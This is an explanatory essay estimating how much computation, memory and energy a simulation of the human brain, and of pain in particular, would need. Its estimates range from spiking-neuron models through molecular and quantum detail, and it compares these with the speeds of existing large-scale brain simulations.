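The brain does not have the energy to erase bits faster than this. Converting this rate into a limit on FLOP/s requires assuming that a computer needs at most one FLOP to imitate each bit erasure. The resulting limit may be too high. A computer that adds two 32-bit numbers and keeps only the sum loses about 32 bits, so if each of the brain's operations erased as many, the limit would fall to about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. But the limit could also be too low, because the brain might do useful things that erase hardly any information and that a computer might need many operations to imitate. Carlsmith thinks the brain's abilities are unlikely to require more FLOP/s than the energy limit suggests, although he does not consider the argument conclusive.

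The limit applies to the computation a brain does, and simulating a brain can easily take more. A program that works out a falling ball's path in small steps does a lot of arithmetic that the ball itself doesn't do. Similarly, a program that tracks the chemistry inside every neuron has to calculate things that simply happen in the brain.

The brain also operates far above the minimum cost. Merkle calculated what it spends on sending signals. Many nerve fibres have gaps in their fatty insulation about a millimetre apart, and a spike jumps from gap to gap. Each jump discharges a stretch of membrane that stores electrical energy as a capacitor does:

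½ × capacitance × voltage² = ½ × (9 × 10^-13) × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules

Each jump of a spike, about a millimetre along a nerve fibre, uses about 5 × 10^-15 joules, nearly two million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. Merkle supposed that about 10 watts of the brain's power go into useful signalling, enough for 2 × 10^15 jumps per second. Recognising an image takes about 100 milliseconds, and in that time a signal can travel some 100 millimetres and cross at most 100 synapses. From this he reasoned that a spike passes roughly one synapse per millimetre, so one jump corresponds to about one synapse operation.

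The result is a fifth of the 10^16 he got by counting synapses. He considered that good agreement, and it may be, given how rough his distance estimate is. But if the energy figure is right and the brain has 10^15 synapses, the average firing rate can be at most 2 spikes per second. This favours Carlsmith's range of 0.1 to 1 over the 10 or 100 in older estimates.

### How the count grows with detail

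Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computation a simulation would need at most of their levels of detail. The more detailed models divide each neuron into compartments, short stretches that are each treated as having a single voltage.

| Level of detail | What the simulation tracks | Steps per biological second | FLOP per biological second | Memory in terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 100 | 10^15 | 50 |
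| Spiking neurons | 10^15 synapses | 1,000 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| Electricity in membranes | 10^15 compartments | 10,000 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| Small molecules in cells | 10^16 compartments, 100 substances in each | 10,000 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| Proteins in cells | 10^16 compartments, 1,000 substances in each | 10,000 | 10^26 | 10^7 |

The paper describes these as order-of-magnitude estimates, and some of the arithmetic is inconsistent. For spiking neurons, it allows 10 FLOP per synapse per step, but 10^15 × 10 × 1,000 is 10^19, not 10^18. For membranes, it allows 1,000 FLOP per compartment per millisecond, which gives a total of 10^21. Its figure of 10^22 instead applies those 1,000 FLOP to every step of a tenth of a millisecond. These tenfold differences matter little in a table that covers eleven orders of magnitude, but they show how approximate its figures are.

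The figure for spiking neurons is still at least a thousand times Carlsmith's middle estimate, although both describe neurons that exchange spikes. Most of the difference arises because Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the program updates every synapse a thousand times per second, whether or not a spike has arrived. If spikes arrive once per second, a synapse has nothing new to process in 999 of those updates. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this can reduce the computation by a couple of orders of magnitude or more. They add that Hodgkin-Huxley neurons are hard to simulate this way because they change continuously, and that in a dense network with many spikes, keeping track of events can take as much computation as the method saves.

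Simulations that researchers have run offer a check. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a model of a patch of cortex with 11 billion synapses. They divide the computer's nominal speed, 11.5 trillion FLOP/s, by the number of synapses and get 1,045 FLOP/s for each. But the computer took 5,942 seconds to simulate one biological second, so each synapse used up to 6 million FLOP per biological second. At that rate, a brain with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would need between 6 × 10^20 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP per biological second. These figures are upper bounds for that program, because processors rarely reach their nominal speed.

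### Why the hardware requirement is so uncertain

Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements of brain emulation "radically uncertain" because nobody knows what level of detail is necessary. They repeat Sandberg and Bostrom's range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, whose upper end corresponds to tracking where groups of proteins sit within each cell. They also repeat a storage range that ends at 1.12 × 10^28 bits. That figure seems to be a misprint in Sandberg and Bostrom's work, which describes 10^15 compartments with 14 one-byte values each, or 1.12 × 10^17 bits in total.

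For more concrete figures, they consider two kinds of model. The simpler one has integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose effects rise and fade in a fixed way. The more complex one uses five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments per neuron and synapses that temporarily weaken or strengthen with use. At 1,200 FLOP per millisecond for each compartment, 86 billion of these more complex neurons would need about 5 × 10^17 FLOP per biological second, not counting the synapses, which often need more computation than the neurons. Even the more complex model leaves out long-term changes in synapses, so the simulated person could not form lasting memories. They could perhaps still report a stubbed toe, but would not remember it the next day.

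The project's leader, Schons, has since estimated in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that a model of a human brain with the simplest neurons would need about 10^19 FLOP/s, 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes) and some 20,000 graphics chips. But he also says that a simple neuron takes one to ten million operations per second, which comes to only 10^17 to 10^18 for 86 billion neurons. His figure for a mouse brain, 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s, is 50 to 100 times the one he and his colleagues gave in 2025. So even for the same very simple model, one research group's estimates can differ by a factor of 100. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle that contributed to the 2025 work, suggested in May 2026 that a human brain would need something like an entire data centre.

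Memory is easier to estimate than speed because it depends on how many numbers describe the brain's state, not on how often they change. It is also the stricter requirement if the simulation can run slowly. El Capitan, a supercomputer at a US national laboratory, has 5.4 petabytes of memory, which is enough for Schons's simple model but less than the 8 petabytes Sandberg and Bostrom estimate for spiking neurons.

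Moving the data is a bigger problem than storing it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the peak speed of processors has roughly tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of only 1.6 and the bandwidth of links between chips by 1.4. Over ten years at those rates, processors would become about 240 times faster, memory 10 times and the links 5 times. This mismatch badly slows brain simulations, because a spike needs very little arithmetic but may have to reach thousands of neurons on other chips. Carlsmith sets the problem aside by assuming that memory and communication never hold the processors up.

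### Whether a budget for tasks is a budget for pain

Carlsmith asks how much computation it would take to do what a brain can do, such as recognise a face or hold a conversation. He does not require the machine to work like a brain inside, so a program using the amount of computation he estimates might, like Block's lookup table, report pain convincingly without doing so. The functional method is especially poor evidence about pain, because it replaces part of the brain with a program that only has to produce similar outputs.

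The mechanistic method is more relevant because it models the cells, but it also leaves out much of what happens inside them. Carlsmith reasons that a process inside a cell can affect how well the brain performs only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model can therefore summarise everything inside the cell, as long as it produces the right signals.

This is reasonable for performance, and also for pain reports, since the muscles of the mouth move only in response to signals from nerves. Whether it is reasonable for pain itself depends on whether pain consists in a pattern of signals between neurons. If it does, a model that reproduces the signals reproduces the pain, and the mechanistic estimate applies. If pain depends partly on what happens within neurons, the model may leave some of it out. Asking the simulated person would not settle the question, because models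 with and without the detail inside neurons would send the same commands to the mouth and so give the same answer.

Sandberg and Bostrom do not answer the question either. Their list of possible goals includes a "mind emulation", which would have the same subjective experiences as the original brain, but they set it aside because of the conceptual problems of consciousness. They discuss pain only as part of simulating the body. They suggest activating pain receptors when a force or temperature is too high, and consider pain from inflammation possibly unnecessary. Without it, a simulated toe would hurt when it hit a door frame but would not keep throbbing as it swelled. Simulating inputs like these takes little computation. They estimate that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s, but most of that is for vision, which is not needed to simulate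 stubbing a toe in the dark.

### What dendrites, glia and chemical signals would add

Of the features that simple models leave out, dendrites could add the most computation. These are the branches on which a neuron receives most of its input, and they can combine signals before passing them on to the cell body. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments per neuron may capture the main effects in many situations. This would multiply the cost of updating the neurons by about the same factor. At the other extreme, Sandberg and Bostrom consider a compartment for every synapse, or about 10,000 per neuron. With Hodgkin-Huxley equations in each, the total is

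10^11 × 10^4 × 1,200 × 1,000 ≈ 10^21 FLOP per biological second

Carlsmith mentions another way to reach the same number. Researchers trained a deep neural network to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron, and using such a network for every neuron in the brain might take about 10^21 FLOP/s. Dendrites may need less computation than this, because imitating a neuron with a deep network may be inefficient. Still, dendrites alone could raise the middle estimate a millionfold.

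Neuromodulators are chemicals that alter how neurons respond, often across a whole region. They include the brain's own opioids, which act on the same receptors as morphine, so pain plausibly depends on them. Zanichelli and colleagues note that there are hundreds of neuropeptides, one family of neuromodulators, and that these can linger because the brain has no dedicated way to clear them. Carlsmith expects neuromodulators to add little to the computation needed, since their signals are slower and less precisely targeted than spikes.

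A rough calculation supports him, with one reservation. Suppose a program divides the brain into cubes 10 micrometres wide, about the size of a small cell body. There would be 1.4 × 10^12 of them. (Sandberg and Bostrom, who suggest such a grid, print 10^18 where the exponent should be 12.) If the program tracks 100 chemicals in each cube and updates each of them ten times per second, at 10 FLOP per update, it needs

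1.4 × 10^12 × 100 × 10 × 10 ≈ 10^16 FLOP per biological second

That is ten times the middle estimate for synapses, though still within Carlsmith's range. With cubes 100 micrometres wide, the figure falls to about 10^13, which is negligible. So Carlsmith's conclusion holds if the chemicals act on fairly large regions, but is less certain if their concentration matters cell by cell.

Glia are the brain's other cells, about as numerous as neurons. They support neurons and can also influence how neurons signal, mostly over seconds. If each glial cell needed 1,000 FLOP ten times per second, 10^11 of them would add 10^15 FLOP per second of brain activity, about doubling the middle estimate. But a single glial cell can touch many synapses. If a simulation had to model its effect on each one separately, the computation needed would grow with the number of synapses and could be much higher.

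All these additions assume that dendrites, neuromodulators and glia affect pain by changing how neurons fire. Morphine seems to work at least partly this way. People in pain say different things after a dose, so a model that left out this effect would also get their behaviour wrong. Carlsmith's estimate for performing tasks should therefore already cover much of the computation that pain requires. If pain depended directly on the chemistry inside cells, regardless of its effect on firing, the relevant figure would be Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^25 operations a second or more, at least ten billion times the middle estimate.

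## How the count changes at the level of atoms and particles

A simulation of every atom in the brain would include the chemistry inside cells, the dendrites and everything else, so nobody would have to decide which parts matter for pain. It would take about 10^43 operations per biological second, about 10^28 times the middle estimate for spikes at synapses.

### Following every atom

A brain is mostly water, so treating all 1.4 kilograms of it as water gives a good estimate of the number of atoms. Eighteen grams of water contain 6 × 10^23 molecules of three atoms each:

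(1,400 ÷ 18) × (6 × 10^23) × 3 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 atoms

The blogger rbharath gives a figure of 2 × 10^25 in *The Ferocious Complexity Of The Cell*, but the calculation divides the weight of the brain's neurons by the weight of a water molecule, so it counts molecules. Multiplying by the three atoms in a water molecule gives 6 × 10^25 atoms. Most of the remaining difference is the rest of the brain, which the calculation leaves out.

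The usual way to simulate atoms is molecular dynamics. The program stores the position and velocity of every atom, works out the force on each one from the atoms around it, moves them all a tiny distance, and repeats. The fastest movement it has to follow is the stretching of the bond between hydrogen and oxygen, which takes about 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds). The time step therefore has to be about one femtosecond. If each atom needs 100 to 1,000 operations per step, one biological second takes

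10^26 × 10^15 × (10^2 to 10^3) = 10^43 to 10^44 operations

This is probably optimistic, because an atom in water has about 400 others within a nanometre. It also relies on programs calculating nearby pairs one by one and dealing with distant atoms in groups. Every charged atom pushes or pulls on every other, so calculating each pair separately would mean about 10^52 pairs per step.

Sandberg and Bostrom reach almost the same total by tracking molecules. They assume 10^25 molecules, 1,000 operations per molecule per step and 10^15 steps per second, which comes to 10^43 operations per second. That is 10^13 times their figure for tracking groups of proteins, mostly because the program has to update molecules a billion times as often. The rest of the increase comes from tracking ten thousand times as many things.

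They allow 31 bytes per molecule, mostly for its position and velocity, so the whole list takes 3.1 × 10^26 bytes. That would fill the memory of nearly 60 billion El Capitan supercomputers. By Landauer's principle, 10^43 operations that each erased a single bit would release at least 3 × 10^22 joules, about as much energy as the world uses in 50 years, while the brain uses 20 joules in the same simulated second.

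According to rbharath, by about 2016 researchers could simulate hundreds of thousands of atoms for milliseconds at a time. A brain has at least 10^20 times as many atoms, and a pain report takes about a thousand times as long.

### Why exact quantum simulation is so much harder

Molecular dynamics treats atoms as small balls that obey Newton's laws, and ordinary versions can't simulate chemical bonds forming or breaking. Cells make and break bonds all the time, for example when they attach phosphate groups to proteins, which is one of the ways an injured toe becomes more sensitive. rbharath points out that most simulations handle such reactions only crudely, and that more accurate ones would need quantum mechanics.

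In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states with a number attached to each. A particle with two possible states, up and down, takes two numbers to describe. Two such particles have four joint possibilities, and three have eight. In general, n particles need 2^n numbers, because descriptions of the individual particles don't always determine the number for each joint possibility.

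With 16 bytes per number, El Capitan could store the state of 48 particles. One more particle would double the list of numbers, and it would no longer fit. The list for 266 particles would have more entries than the observable universe has atoms, and the list for 10^26 particles would have about 10^(3 × 10^25). The program has to update the whole list at every step, so the number of operations grows in the same way. Real atoms would need even longer lists, because they have many more than two possible states.

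Chemists avoid most of this work by approximating, which often succeeds because particles far apart are usually only weakly correlated. A quantum computer could avoid it too, because its parts can be in superpositions, and the number of parts it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of particles. Sandberg and Bostrom list a quantum level with about 10^26 atoms and 10^13 to 10^20 steps per second, but do not give a total for the computation required.

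In *A Simulacrum of Revenge*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre tells a story about a djinn who tries to torture a man by simulating him in full quantum detail. Describing the man and his surroundings takes a list of about 10^(1.6 × 10^29) numbers. The djinn first computes the state step by step, then rewrites it as a sum of states with definite energies. Each of these changes so simply over time that, after one enormous calculation, the djinn can jump straight to any later moment. It then worries about whether the man suffers a tenth as much if it computes only a tenth of the moments, a question Aguirre does not answer. The story shows that the number of operations per biological second depends on the method, and that a method can give the right state at the end of the second without computing the states in between.

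### How much information a brain can hold

Vasco Grilo has argued that nobody could store a brain's exact state anyway. He had reposted the pen-and-paper argument from another website, and a reader had objected that, with unlimited time and paper, a person could simulate a brain by hand. In reply, Grilo divided the brain's volume, about 1.2 litres, by the Planck volume. This is a cube whose sides are about 1.6 × 10^-35 metres long, the scale at which physicists expect ordinary ideas of space to break down. Allowing one bit for each cube gives

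0.00120 ÷ (4.22 × 10^-105) = 2.84 × 10^101 bits

The universe has only about 10^80 atoms, and a digital computer needs more than one atom per bit.

The reader answered that physics puts a much firmer limit on the information in a given region, called the Bekenstein bound after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. It depends on the radius R of a sphere that encloses the system and on the system's total energy E:

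bits ≤ 2πRE ÷ (ħc ln 2)

Here c is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Nearly all of a brain's energy is in its mass, so E is mc². A sphere of 1.2 litres has a radius of 0.066 metres, which gives

2π × 0.066 × 1.4 × (3 × 10^8) ÷ (1.05 × 10^-34 × 0.693) ≈ 2.4 × 10^42 bits

Grilo's figure is about 10^59 times higher because he assumed that every tiny cube could hold its own bit. Physical details that small take a huge amount of energy, and energy has gravity, so packing enough of them into a region the size of a brain would turn it into a black hole. That black hole would be 13 centimetres across, weigh as much as seven Earths and hold about 8 × 10^67 bits, the most that a region of this size can hold. The bound for the brain is lower still because the brain weighs so much less.

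A warm brain falls far short of even the lower bound. Judging by the measured entropy of water, it takes about 12 bits to specify the state of one molecule at ordinary temperatures.

| What the figure describes | Bits |
|---|---|
| Molecules in 1.4 kg of warm water | 6 × 10^26 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's list of molecules | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| Bekenstein bound for a brain | 2.4 × 10^42 |
| Black hole the size of a brain | 8 × 10^67 |
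| One bit per Planck volume | 2.84 × 10^101 |

Grilo is therefore wrong that the universe has too few atoms to record which state a brain is in. His conclusion would hold for an exact quantum simulation on an ordinary computer, but for a different reason. The bound limits the number of distinguishable states, and a superposition can have a separate number for each. With 6 × 10^26 bits there are 2^(6 × 10^26) such states, and storing a number for each would take far more than 10^101 bits.

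### Copying a typical second instead of the exact one

Even the simulation with 10^43 operations would not reproduce what the atoms in a particular brain did. Molecules in a warm liquid collide so often that a tiny error in their positions grows about threefold every picosecond (10^-12 seconds). If the program stores each position to 16 digits, the simulated positions stop matching the true ones within about 35 picoseconds. To keep them matched for a whole second, the program would have to store hundreds of billions of digits for every number. It would also need starting positions and velocities that precise, which quantum mechanics rules out.

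Like coarser models, the simulation can copy only the brain's typical behaviour. Its molecules would move at the right range of speeds, and its ion channels (the pores that let charged atoms through the cell membrane) would open about as often as real ones. This seems to be enough for pain. Moving a single water molecule in the brain of a person with a stubbed toe would, within a tiny fraction of a second, leave all the molecules around it in different places than they would otherwise have been. It would be strange if the pain depended on that. A stubbed toe still hurts during a fever, even though the fever alters the motion of every molecule in the brain.

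If only typical behaviour matters, most of the atomic detail is unnecessary. A single ion channel and its surroundings might contain 100,000 atoms, and simulating them for one millisecond takes at least 10^19 operations. But if a neuroscientist has already measured how likely the channel is to open at each voltage, a program can draw a random number to determine whether it opens, which takes about ten operations. The program would predict how such channels behave in general, but not when this particular one opens.

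Sandberg and Bostrom suggest testing such shortcuts by modelling a small piece of brain in as much detail as possible, then simplifying the model until its behaviour noticeably changes. This test could justify leaving the atoms out of a simulation of the brain's signals, but it could not detect a feeling that depended on the atoms without affecting the signals.

### Whether quantum effects last long enough to matter

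If the brain used quantum superpositions to compute, random numbers would be a poor substitute for them. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff have proposed that the brain does this in microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. Penrose also argues that human understanding involves something no computation can reproduce. If the same were true of pain, an ordinary computer could not simulate it with any number of operations.

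A superposition is useful for computing only as long as its possibilities can still affect one another. This stops when surrounding particles start to behave differently depending on which possibility is the case. After this process, called decoherence, the system behaves for practical purposes as if it were in just one of the states. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how quickly decoherence would happen in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. If the neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, each of those ions would be in a superposition of inside and outside, and one ion colliding with a water molecule would be enough to destroy the neuron's superposition. For a single ion, a collision takes about 10^-14 seconds, so with a million ions the first one comes within about 10^-20 seconds.

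Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would last 10^-13 seconds. The brain processes that matter for thought take 10^-3 to 10^-1 seconds, so he concluded that they follow classical physics and that existing neural simulations don't need to include superpositions. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007), a review by sceptical physicists, takes the same view.

In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński accept Tegmark's result for neurons but dispute his result for microtubules. They object that his formula makes superpositions last longer as the temperature rises, when heat should destroy them faster. They also say he analysed the wrong model, because he assumed that the two possibilities were at least 24 nanometres apart, the width of a microtubule, whereas their theory only needs atomic nuclei to shift by about the width of a nucleus.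 With this and other changes, they calculate that superpositions last 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds, or up to 10^-1 seconds if gel inside the cell keeps the nearby water ordered.

Most of that increase comes from the smaller shift, which is about ten million times shorter than Tegmark's. A smaller difference between the possibilities makes a superposition last longer, but it also makes it harder to see how the superposition could affect whether a neuron fires. Hagan and colleagues point to anaesthetic gases, which switch off consciousness by disturbing weak quantum forces inside proteins. This is weak evidence for quantum computing, because such forces act between all molecules, and molecular dynamics includes them as ordinary attractions.

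Later estimates of how long quantum states last in microtubules still disagree. *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* (2025) gives 1 to 100 femtoseconds. *Quantum Models of Mind* gives a nanosecond in one calculation and 0.1 femtoseconds in another, depending on whether the disturbance comes from ions or from dipoles, which are molecules with a positive and a negative end. *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation* (2025) gets about a microsecond by assuming that ordered water shields the tubes, but acknowledges that a few hundred femtoseconds would be too short for quantum computing. According to *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* (2026), estimates for the same proposal differ by twelve orders of magnitude because researchers start from different assumptions about the microscopic details.

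Dewan (2026), in *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media*, argues that Tegmark underestimated the decoherence time in microtubules because he treated each disturbance as independent of the last. In Dewan's formula, the decoherence time is the square root of the product of Tegmark's time and the time over which the surroundings stay correlated. The formula should be used with caution because it gives zero for surroundings with no memory, when it is supposed to give Tegmark's result. Even if the formula is right, the superposition would last only about 3 × 10^-12 seconds if the correlations lasted 10^-10 seconds, which is at least a thousand times longer than they last in water.

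The physicist Matthew Fisher has proposed a different candidate, the spins of phosphorus nuclei. *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* reports his estimate that these spins could stay coherent for about a second in solution and about a day inside a certain calcium phosphate cluster. They last because they interact so little with everything else. But they would presumably have to affect neurons to change what a person feels or says, and Tegmark argues that any quantum process decoheres as soon as it communicates with neurons.

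Nobody has shown that the brain computes with superpositions, and even if it does, that would not necessarily explain pain. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) notes that a large conceptual gap remains between microtubules and phenomena such as perception and self-awareness. Microtubules might also process information without superpositions. Sandberg and Bostrom list a 2006 estimate by Tuszyński that treats the state of each protein unit in the tubes as a bit and gives 10^28 operations per second, far below 10^43.

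Quantum chance could also affect the brain without lasting superpositions. Tegmark summarises an argument by the physicist Henry Stapp that the brain's overall pattern of activity can depend on a few synapses, which can in turn depend on the positions of a few calcium atoms. *Co-operativity in neurons and the role of noise in brain* (2007) makes a similar but quite speculative suggestion about single ion channels. If these suggestions are right, a few atoms might determine whether someone says "ow" or "that hurts". A simulation could still copy the brain's typical behaviour by choosing between the two at random with the right probabilities.

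### Particles as a measure of moral importance

Atoms might also matter morally in their own right, quite apart from what they do in a brain. Brian Tomasik explores this in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. He notes that the observable universe has about 10^80 hydrogen atoms, while Earth has about 10^30 bacteria, 10^19 insects and 10^10 people. Suppose a hydrogen atom counted for 10^-70 of a person. All the hydrogen together would then count for

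10^80 × 10^-70 = 10^10 people

which is as much as all of humanity. With any larger weight, hydrogen would matter more than people do.

Tomasik adds that atoms have very high "clock speeds" because they interact so quickly, and that this may increase their moral weight per second. Some atomic vibrations repeat about 10^14 times per second, whereas a typical neuron fires about once per second. If moral weight rose in proportion, hydrogen would still match humanity's moral weight even if each atom's weight before this adjustment were as low as 10^-84.

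At 10^-70 of a person each, the atoms in a brain add up to about 10^-44 of a person, and so do the atoms in 1.4 litres of water. Oddly, the brain's total is the same whether the person is in agony from a stubbed toe, asleep or dead. The total for a supercomputer would also be almost the same whether it was simulating a brain in pain or calculating the weather.

Measuring information processing instead of counting atoms seems more promising. Freitas (1984), in *Xenopsychology*, a magazine article about alien minds, proposed a "sentience quotient" for comparing any two thinking things in the universe. He had defined it in an earlier manuscript, *Xenology*, in effect as

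SQ = log₁₀(bits processed per second ÷ mass in kilograms)

The scale runs from -70 to 50, and human brains score about 13. A system with the lowest score would have the mass of the observable universe and take longer than the age of the universe to process one bit. The highest score is close to the quantum limit on how fast a kilogram of matter can process information.

The name is misleading because, as Tomasik points out, "sentience" here need not mean consciousness. A one-kilogram graphics chip that performed 10^15 operations per second on 32-bit numbers would score above 16, more than a person. If every collision between molecules counted as one bit, a kilogram of water would score about 38. Running the same simulation a thousand times slower on the same machine lowers the quotient by 3. But the quotient is the same for two brains as for one, and it doesn't depend on whether a brain is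 in pain or enjoying a meal.

A very large number of fast particles is not enough to make a mind, which is a problem for all these measures. A brain can notice damage, remember it, want it to stop and talk about it because of how its parts are connected. Boiling the brain would keep nearly all its atoms and speed them up, but destroy those connections. Someone who thinks that pain depends on this organisation has no reason to attribute even a tiny share of pain to a single hydrogen atom.

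Tomasik also thinks that a computation's complexity matters more than its physical size, but he places all computations on one continuum, from basic physics up to brains. He compares a hand that jerks back from a hot stove with two protons that repel each other. In both cases, a condition triggers withdrawal, although the reflex is vastly more complicated. If a critic replies that the reflex is unconscious, one can add further effects in the brain until it becomes conscious, and likewise add effects around the protons until the repulsion has left lasting traces in its surroundings. Tomasik sees no point on the continuum where a process becomes too simple to matter at all.

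This makes a sharp cutoff hard to justify, but it doesn't show that protons matter, because moral weight could fall smoothly to zero well before it reached a proton. The comparison with the stove doesn't establish that the weight stays above zero all the way down, as Tomasik's argument requires, or that it stays above 10^-70, as it must for hydrogen to matter more than people today.

He argues that the constant tiny fluctuations in empty space would outweigh all of history at almost any weight above zero, even one much smaller than 10^-70. This is because he estimates that intelligent life could last at most 10^200 years, while empty space would continue for vastly longer. But he mentions a 2014 proposal by the physicist Sean Carroll and colleagues that such fluctuations do not really happen in space that empty.

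It is also unclear whether any of this would count as pain. Electrons repel each other but attract protons, and Tomasik thinks happiness is about as likely as suffering to be the larger of the two in physics. He also doubts that the sums are reliable. Someone might give equal credence to the view that atoms matter slightly and the view that they don't matter at all. If a person's importance is the fixed unit, atoms matter more overall because there are so many of them. If an atom's importance is the unit, people matter more, because on the second view a person matters infinitely more than an atom. The answer therefore depends on the unit, and he knows of no objective way to choose one. He suggests giving about a quarter of one's efforts to the most speculative possibilities, such as suffering in physics.

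## How fast brain simulations run, from pencil and paper to supercomputers

Of the simulations that have as many neurons as a human brain and a published speed, the fastest takes 65 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. It uses some of the simplest neuron models, so a more detailed simulation would run more slowly on the same machine. Nobody has simulated a whole human brain at the level of molecules or atoms, but we can roughly estimate how long that would take from the operation counts.

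### The largest simulations so far

*Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) compares the team's human-sized simulation, now called the Digital Brain, with about a dozen earlier ones. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent simulation of a mouse's cortex and the team's own human-sized model. In the table, a node is one of the linked computers that make up a supercomputer.

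| Year | Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | IBM's C2, rat-sized cortex | 58 million | 461 billion | Blue Gene/L | 65 |
| 2012 | IBM's Compass | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Blue Gene/Q | 388 |
| 2014 | Network on the K computer | 1.9 billion | 11 trillion | 82,944 nodes | 2,482 |
| 2019 | Larger network on the K computer | 6 billion | 24.5 trillion | 63,504 nodes | 322 |
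| 2021 | Human-sized cerebellum on the K computer | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 82,944 nodes | 416 or 578 |
| 2023 | Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics chips | 65 to 119 |
| 2025 | Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | not given |
| 2026 | CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | not given |

The first row and the Digital Brain can be compared fairly because both simulations used one-millisecond steps and their neurons fired about seven times per second. In 16 years, researchers went from simulating a rat-sized cortex to simulating a network with 1,500 times as many neurons and 100 times as many synapses, at the same speed relative to real time. In a simulation running 65 times slower than real time, a person who stubbed a toe would start to speak about 50 seconds after the impact and finish saying "that hurts" about 30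 seconds later.

The other rows are harder to compare. The runs on the K computer, a Japanese supercomputer, used steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so they had to update every neuron ten times as often. Lu and colleagues give a factor of 416 for the cerebellum, while Zanichelli and colleagues give 578 for what seems to be the same model. Software also matters a great deal. The second network on the K computer had twice as many synapses as the first and used fewer nodes, yet it ran nearly eight times faster, probably partly because its neurons connected according to distance, so fewer spikes had to travel far.

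The factor also depends on how active the brain is. The Digital Brain took 65 seconds when its neurons fired 7 times per second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 and 118.8 seconds at 30, so four times as many spikes took less than twice as long. By extrapolation, it would still take about 50 seconds if no neuron fired.

CerebroSim, published in September 2026, is the largest of these simulations. It runs on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, and its 100 trillion synapses reach the low end of estimates for a human brain. Feng and colleagues report that the main part of the run took about 50 minutes, but they give no slowdown factor. The factor would be about 3,000 if those 50 minutes covered one second of brain activity, or about 50 if they covered a minute.

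The machine performed 2.4 × 10^16 operations per second, or about 7 × 10^19 over the whole run. That total could cover one second of a very demanding simulation or many seconds of an easier one, so we cannot work out how much time was simulated from the machine's speed.

Feng and colleagues do not give a speed relative to real time for their mouse cortex simulation either. It ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and models the electrical behaviour of each neuron in much more detail than the human-sized simulations do. The extra detail requires more computation per neuron, so each node simulated about 60 neurons, while each node in CerebroSim simulated nearly 5 million.

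### Simulations that run faster than a brain

Small networks already run faster than real time on ordinary hardware. In *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021) simulated the widely used patch of cortex, which they count as about 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. They ran a general-purpose program on one or two computers with 128 processor cores each. Simulating one second of biological time took 0.7 seconds on one computer and 0.59 on two according to their text, but 0.67 and 0.53 according to their table of results. Three years earlier, the same program had needed at least 2.5 seconds per biological second on older machines.

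Kurth and colleagues want such speeds to study learning and development, which take hours or days in a living brain. A factor of 1 is enough to control a robot.

They also measured the energy. Each spike arriving at a synapse used about 0.33 microjoules. The middle estimates for a human brain, 3 × 10^14 synapses and 0.3 spikes per second, give roughly 10^14 arrivals per biological second:

10^14 × (3.3 × 10^-7) ≈ 3 × 10^7 joules

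That is about 9 kilowatt-hours, while the brain uses 20 joules in a second. A whole-brain simulation would probably need even more energy per spike, because its spikes would have to travel between thousands of computers.

The largest faster-than-real-time simulation that Lu and colleagues list is of a cerebellum the size of a cat's, with a billion neurons. In 2019, a supercomputer with 1,280 processors simulated one biological second of it in 0.78 seconds. The cerebellum is unusually easy to simulate this fast because its structure is very regular and most of its neurons have few synapses.

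Specialised hardware can run much faster, with factors of 0.05 for the cluster of reconfigurable chips and 0.0001 for BrainScaleS. BrainScaleS can therefore simulate a day of brain activity in less than nine seconds. Its circuits have real voltages that rise and fall as the neurons' would, so it doesn't have to calculate them step by step. However, it is too small to hold the full patch.

Digital brain chips come in larger systems, such as Intel's Hala Point, which Zanichelli and colleagues mention. It has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. That is about 1/75 of the brain's neurons but less than 1/700 of its synapses, even on the lowest estimate of the brain's synapse count.

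### Why adding chips does not always add speed

If arithmetic were the only thing that took time, the Digital Brain would run much faster than life. Its equations need roughly 30 operations per neuron in each step, so one biological second takes about

86 billion × 30 × 1,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^15 operations

Delivering the spikes adds a few hundred trillion more operations, for a total of about 3 × 10^15. The 14,012 graphics chips can in theory perform 1.26 × 10^17 operations per second, so they should finish in about 0.02 seconds. They actually took 65 seconds, nearly three thousand times as long.

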